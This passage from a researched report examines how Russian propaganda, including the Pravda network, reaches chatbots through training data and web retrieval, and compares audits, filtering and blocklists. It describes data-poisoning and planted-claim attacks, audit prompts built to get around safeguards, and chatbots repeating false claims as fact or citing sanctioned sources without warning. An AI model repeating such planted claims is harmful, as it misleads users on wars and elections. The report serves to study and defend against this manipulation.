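Li and colleagues also tested retrieval, using 720 questions about which country owns a disputed territory. The questions covered 251 territories and were in English and the claimants' languages. For each question, software found the most relevant state media articles and supplied them to one of four models: GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini, Command-R or Llama 3.1 8B.

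In one version, the software searched only Russian outlets for a question in Russian, only Ukrainian outlets for a question in Ukrainian, and so on. This made the models' answers differ most across languages, particularly when the outlets had published the articles in English for foreign readers. In another version, the software searched the state media of every claimant together. The answers then became more consistent across languages but agreed less often with the answer key.

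Retrieving state media lowered agreement with the answer key in 8 of 16 setups and raised it in 2, compared with no retrieval. Retrieving Wikipedia articles raised agreement in 7 of 8 setups, but the answer key came from Wikipedia, which gave those articles an advantage.

The experiment covers only the last stage of the retrieval route, because the collection contained only state media and those articles did not compete with ordinary web pages. All four models date from 2024, and newer ones may treat such sources differently. A closer test of grooming would add a few false pages to a large, ordinary collection and vary the number of accurate pages competing with them.

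### Filtering training data

Developers can try to remove propaganda before training. The Latvian company Tilde did this for a 30-billion-parameter model that covers 34 European languages, described in *TildeOpen LLM* (Bergmanis, Kronis and colleagues, 2026). The team first blocked websites linked to propaganda, using blacklists that draw on bans by authorities such as Latvia's media regulator. The remaining Russian text still contained strongly anti-Western and anti-Ukrainian material, so the team sorted the Russian documents into 200 groups by topic and deleted the groups whose keywords concerned geopolitics, history, war or LGBT issues. In total, the filtering removed about 5% of the Russian documents.

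Deleting whole topics removes copies on sites that aren't on any blacklist. That matters if the Chinese case is typical, since 88% of the matching documents there came from outside known government and news sites. But this kind of filtering also removes accurate reporting on the same topics, including reporting by independent Russian journalists. A model trained on little Russian text about the war may depend more on what it finds through live search. The main benchmarks for the base model cover grammar, reading comprehension, reasoning and general knowledge, so they don't measure whether the filter changed its political answers.

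Tilde removed near-duplicate text as well, but its topic filter applied only to Russian, so the Pravda network's translated copies could have passed both.

Filters that look for strange or badly written text are a poor defence against propaganda that reads like ordinary news. Some developers now use a model to rewrite web pages before training on them. Graf and colleagues found in tests that this removed the gibberish used in backdoor attacks but preserved about two thirds of the planted claims about companies.

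## What audits of deployed chatbots found

Auditors ask deployed chatbots a fixed set of questions, then classify the answers and the sources they cite. Most audits test chatbots that can search the web, so they mainly measure the influence of search results rather than training data. Auditors have reported that chatbots repeat pro-Kremlin claims in 5%, 33% or 70% of answers, depending on what the auditors asked and what they counted.

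### How often chatbots repeat false claims

In NewsGuard's March 2025 audit, Sadeghi and Blachez tested ten chatbots, including ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and Copilot, on 15 false claims that the Pravda network had spread. They asked about each claim in three ways. The "innocent" prompt was neutral, the "leading" prompt was worded as if the claim were true, and the "malign" prompt was meant to make the chatbot produce misinformation, sometimes with instructions for getting around its safeguards. Of the 450 answers, 33.5% repeated the false claim, 48.2% debunked it and 18.2% did neither.

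In one prompt, auditors asked why Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky, had banned Truth Social, Donald Trump's social media platform. Six of the ten chatbots presented the ban as fact, although the platform had never been available in Ukraine.

*LLMs grooming or data voids?*, by Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues (2025), reported a much lower figure that October. On 22 April 2025, the team tested 13 English prompts on ChatGPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Copilot and Grok-2. Five prompts came from NewsGuard's report, five closely matched obscure stories on Pravda sites, and three concerned claims that reputable media had widely debunked. The team entered each prompt into each chatbot eight times, four from Manchester and four from Bern. Of the 416 answers, 21 (5%) confirmed the false claim and 34 (8%) cited a Pravda site.

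Those 416 answers are repeated responses to only 13 prompts, so they provide less evidence than answers to 416 different prompts would. Apart from Gemini, the chatbots rarely changed their verdict when asked again. A different set of 13 prompts could easily have given a different percentage.

Alyukov and colleagues criticised NewsGuard for not publishing its full set of prompts or its coding scheme, and for relying on obscure prompts designed to evade safety filters. They also said it had mixed up claims that chatbots repeated with claims that chatbots flagged as disinformation. The complaint about prompts is fair, because NewsGuard quoted only a few of its 45 prompts, a third of them were deliberately manipulative, and readers can't tell from the overall figure how many failures the manipulative prompts caused.

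NewsGuard said it counted an answer as a debunk if it called the claim misinformation, and as a failure if it repeated the claim with no more than a warning to be cautious. The 33.5% figure therefore probably includes some hedged answers that Alyukov and colleagues would not have counted, but it should not include answers that clearly called the claim false.

The Global Disinformation Index (GDI), which studies online disinformation, reported the highest figure. For *Russia benefitting from Data Voids to influence LLMs* (October 2026), it tested Claude Sonnet 5 and Mistral Large only on data voids, here meaning topics that Kremlin-aligned sites promote and mainstream outlets barely cover. Each model gave 128 answers about contested or false claims. Claude repeated the claim in 70% of them and Mistral in 71%.

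The percentages make many of those answers look worse than they were. One question was whether Russia had taken control of the Ukrainian village of Volnoye, which GDI says had not happened. Claude reported the Russian defence ministry's announcement but added that it had found the news only in Russian state media, with no independent confirmation. Under GDI's categories, such an answer repeats the claim and flags it. Mistral's eight answers to the same question ranged from finding no evidence of a takeover to stating it as fact.

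Among answers that repeated a claim, 60% of Claude's flagged or contradicted it and 28% presented it as true, compared with 20% and 48% of Mistral's. Claude therefore presented the claim as true in about 20% of all 128 answers, and Mistral in about 34%.

The three headline figures measure different things:

| Audit | Result | Questions | Answers | What counted as repeating the claim |
|---|---|---|---|---|
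| Alyukov and colleagues | 5% | 13 prompts, ten of them narrow | 416, from four chatbots | Confirming that it is true |
| Sadeghi and Blachez | 33.5% | 15 false claims, each with a neutral, a leading and a manipulative prompt | 450, from ten chatbots | Stating it as fact or with only a caveat |
| GDI | 70–71% | Claims with little or no mainstream coverage | 128 from each of two models | Including it, even if the answer also disputes it |

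These figures don't measure how often ordinary users encounter false claims. Alyukov and colleagues suggest that AI companies publish aggregated data on real use to make such an estimate possible.

### Citing, repeating and endorsing a claim

A chatbot can cite a propaganda site while refuting it, or repeat the site's claim without a link. In the study by Alyukov and colleagues, Gemini gave 14 of the 21 answers that confirmed a false claim, but almost all the links to Pravda sites came from Copilot. Of the 34 answers with Pravda links, only four used them to support a false claim. About two thirds of the other 30 warned that the claim was unverified or connected it to known disinformation. The rest presented the Pravda story among "conflicting reports", which gives it some credibility without endorsing it.

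The British think tank Demos tried to separate these outcomes in a test of five models, published as *GEO for Geopolitics* (Miller, Perry and Devine, 2026). "GEO" stands for generative engine optimisation, the practice of getting content into chatbots' answers. The paper studied claims from the Foundation to Battle Injustice, which presents itself as a human rights group. Yevgeny Prigozhin, the late leader of Russia's Wagner mercenary force, founded it in 2021, and it is under US and EU sanctions.

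The researchers took 50 narratives from ten of the foundation's articles and wrote prompts in English, French and German. The prompts produced 3,000 answers, according to Miller's *AI Manipulation*. Nilsson-Julien (2026), in *AI chatbots citing Russian propaganda sourced from EU-sanctioned outlet*, reports that 52% of the answers rejected or debunked the claims in some way, while 16.6% endorsed them, repeated them uncritically or treated them as a legitimate part of the debate. OpenAI's GPT-4.1 Mini, for example, cited one of the foundation's articles as evidence that Ukraine was sending processed human meat to army warehouses and shops.

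The remaining 30.9% discussed the topic without telling the user about the sanctioned source. Some of those answers may have been accurate, so adding them to the 16.6% would exaggerate how often the models spread propaganda.

Two of the companies objected to the choice of models. OpenAI told Nilsson-Julien that it had since retired the model, which was available only to developers and not in ChatGPT. Mistral said that its finished product has reasoning and context checks that the raw model lacks. Consumers may therefore see better answers than Demos did, although other companies can build products on such models.

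Counting links can also miss sources that a chatbot used. In *The attribution crisis in LLM search results*, Strauss, Yang and colleagues (2026) examined about 14,000 logged conversations and found that search-enabled models frequently answer without crediting the web pages they read. Claude Sonnet 5 sometimes searched in a way that produced no citations, so GDI's researchers had to infer its sources from the text of its answers.

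None of these outcomes reveals what is in a model's weights, and even a citation doesn't prove that the cited page changed the answer.

A test without web search comes closer to measuring what a model has learned. The Institute of the Estonian Language tested 60 models, without web search or other outside help, on 75 questions about 14 propaganda narratives (*These LLMs are the best at resisting Russian propaganda*, 2026). Claude models took the top places and Mistral's newest model came in the bottom third, according to The Decoder's *How easily can Russian propaganda fool AI models?* A Claude model scored the answers and may have favoured its own family, although disinformation experts validated the scoring model. A low score still would not show that planted pages were responsible, because tuning also affects how readily a model challenges a false premise.

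### Data voids or grooming?

Alyukov and colleagues concluded that data voids, rather than grooming, explain most of the citations they saw. They reasoned that if grooming had worked, chatbots would cite Pravda sites in response to many kinds of prompt. But all 34 answers that cited these sites were responses to narrow prompts, 14 to NewsGuard's and 20 to the ones modelled on Pravda stories, and none were responses to the three broad prompts.

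This is evidence that Pravda content has not spread widely through chatbots' answers, though three broad prompts are a very small sample. It is weaker evidence against grooming, because planted pages are most likely to succeed in data voids anyway. The same pattern would appear whether or not someone had filled the void on purpose.

Alyukov and colleagues accept that a campaign could target data voids, but they doubt that the Pravda network does, because it copies pro-Kremlin material whether or not Western media cover the subject. Even without targeting them, a network that publishes thousands of articles a day will fill many voids. NewsGuard doesn't treat the two explanations as rivals either. In June 2025, four months before the study came out, Sadeghi described data voids as gaps that propaganda exploits.

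Invented stories also create their own data voids, as the one about the Danish F-16 instructor did. On 20 October 2026, the day after early voting began in Texas, a video appeared that falsely accused James Talarico, the Democratic candidate for the US Senate, of misconduct. The video was linked to Russia and probably AI-generated. Google's and Microsoft's AI tools repeated its falsehoods, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *AI Chatbots Could Lend Influence Campaigns New Credibility*. Its makers may have been targeting only voters, in which case the video was not LLM grooming.

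According to The Cipher Brief's *AI Summaries Are Susceptible to Manipulation*, research so far suggests that data voids are the weak spot. However, two audits that counted all kinds of Russian state sources also found them in answers on prominent subjects.

*Talking points* (Maristany de las Casas, 2025), an ISD study published in October 2025, put 300 queries to ChatGPT, Gemini, Grok and DeepSeek in English, Spanish, French, German and Italian. The queries covered five aspects of the war in Ukraine, including peace talks, war crimes and attitudes to NATO. The chatbots cited Russian state-attributed sources, such as state media and sites tied to Russian intelligence, in 18% of answers. The rate was 11% for neutral questions, 18% for biased ones and 24% for "malicious" ones, which demanded material to support a fixed opinion.

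Only two links in the ISD test led to the Pravda network. ISD classified the sources but did not measure how often answers endorsed their claims. It also said that limited data access made it impossible to tell whether grooming was happening on a large scale.

The largest audit came from the NATO Strategic Communications Centre of Excellence (StratCom COE), a NATO-accredited organisation in Riga. *LLM grooming, measured* (Bergmanis-Korāts, Tampere and Fillies, 2026) analysed 18,263 answers related to Latvia's 2026 parliamentary election from Claude, Gemini, OpenAI's search and Google's AI Overviews. In Russian, 34.6% of answers cited a source that a hostile state owned or influenced, compared with 9.8% in English and 4.0% in Latvian.

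The Pravda network accounted for only 1% of these hostile-state citations, and most of the rest were to openly Russian state media and institutions. The answers were generally factual but rarely identified sources as state-linked. Re:Baltica's *Experiment* (2025) reported a similar result from an earlier Latvian test, in which Grok cited the Russian newspaper *Izvestia* in response to questions in Russian.

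The share of answers citing hostile-state sources did not rise before the election. Bergmanis-Korāts and colleagues took this as a sign that the language gap came mainly from how chatbots select sources, not from coordinated interference. The flat trend makes a late surge in interference unlikely, but it doesn't rule out a campaign that publishes steadily all year. Their comparison with Sweden's 2026 election is better evidence for their conclusion, because 20.9% of Russian-language answers there cited such sources even though Sweden has far fewer Russian-speaking voters for a campaign to target.

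Ordinary search results also differ by language. *SWARM* (Tonneau, Dubey and colleagues, 2026) examined results collected in January 2024 from Google, Bing, Yandex and DuckDuckGo for queries about 20 pro-Kremlin narratives. Trained coders judged whether each of 2,183 pages supported the narrative. The share that did was 36% in Russian and 20% in English. A chatbot that relies on such results will probably show some of the same difference.

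StratCom COE also found that hostile-state sources appeared most often on well-documented topics. If data voids explained most of these citations, the sources should have appeared most often on poorly documented topics. But Alyukov and colleagues counted only Pravda sites, which may rank well only when little else matches the query. Russian state media and ministries publish a great deal in Russian on major topics, so they can appear in results even when many other sources are available. GDI's audit can't settle the question because it tested only data voids.

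Data voids probably matter most for covert sites and invented claims, while the language of the question matters most for citations of open state media. The two can overlap, because a topic with plenty of coverage in Latvian may have little independent coverage in Russian. Neither pattern by itself shows that anyone wrote the pages for chatbots.

### Blocking propaganda sites

One remedy is to keep known propaganda sites out of a chatbot's search results, which GDI tried on Claude with a list of 191 sites. The sites appeared in the search results for 30 of 34 matched answers without the list, and for only one with it. But the answers agreed with the claims about as often in both conditions (10 of 34 in one and 13 of 34 in the other), and the sample was too small to show a difference.

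A list also misses reposts on other sites. In the ISD test, ChatGPT cited an RT article in answers to Italian, Spanish and German questions, but the link went to an Azerbaijani site that had copied it.

Tonneau and colleagues combined four public lists of propaganda sites and checked the combined list against their coders' judgements. It flagged only 35% of the 388 pages that supported a pro-Kremlin narrative, and only 43% of the pages it flagged supported one. Of the 251 supporting pages it missed, 69% were on the sites of mainstream news outlets, governments, international organisations or fact-checkers.

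Many of those missed pages were probably ordinary opinion or reporting rather than planted propaganda. One was a commentary in the German newspaper *taz* arguing that sanctions had hurt Europe instead of Russia. The list also performed much better on Russian pages than on German ones, scoring 0.64 and 0.07 respectively on a scale from 0 to 1 that combines how many supporting pages a method finds with how often it is right. Blocking may therefore help most in Russian, where StratCom COE found the most citations of hostile-state sources.

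NewsGuard reports a much better result in *Two Data Filters Appear Able to Protect LLMs from Russian Infection*, where its chief operating officer says that adding two of its datasets to commercial models as guardrails "completely eliminated" false claims from their answers. The ten leading chatbots gave Russian disinformation in one of every five answers to the same prompts. NewsGuard sells this kind of data, and the test used known false claims, so the result is weak evidence of how the guardrails would handle new ones.

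Software can also judge each page by its text instead of its address. In Tonneau and colleagues' collection, OpenAI's GPT-5.4 found 69% of the pages that coders had marked as supporting a pro-Kremlin narrative, and 73% of the pages it flagged were ones the coders had marked. But the marked pages include the *taz* commentary, so a filter built this way would be meant to remove it too.
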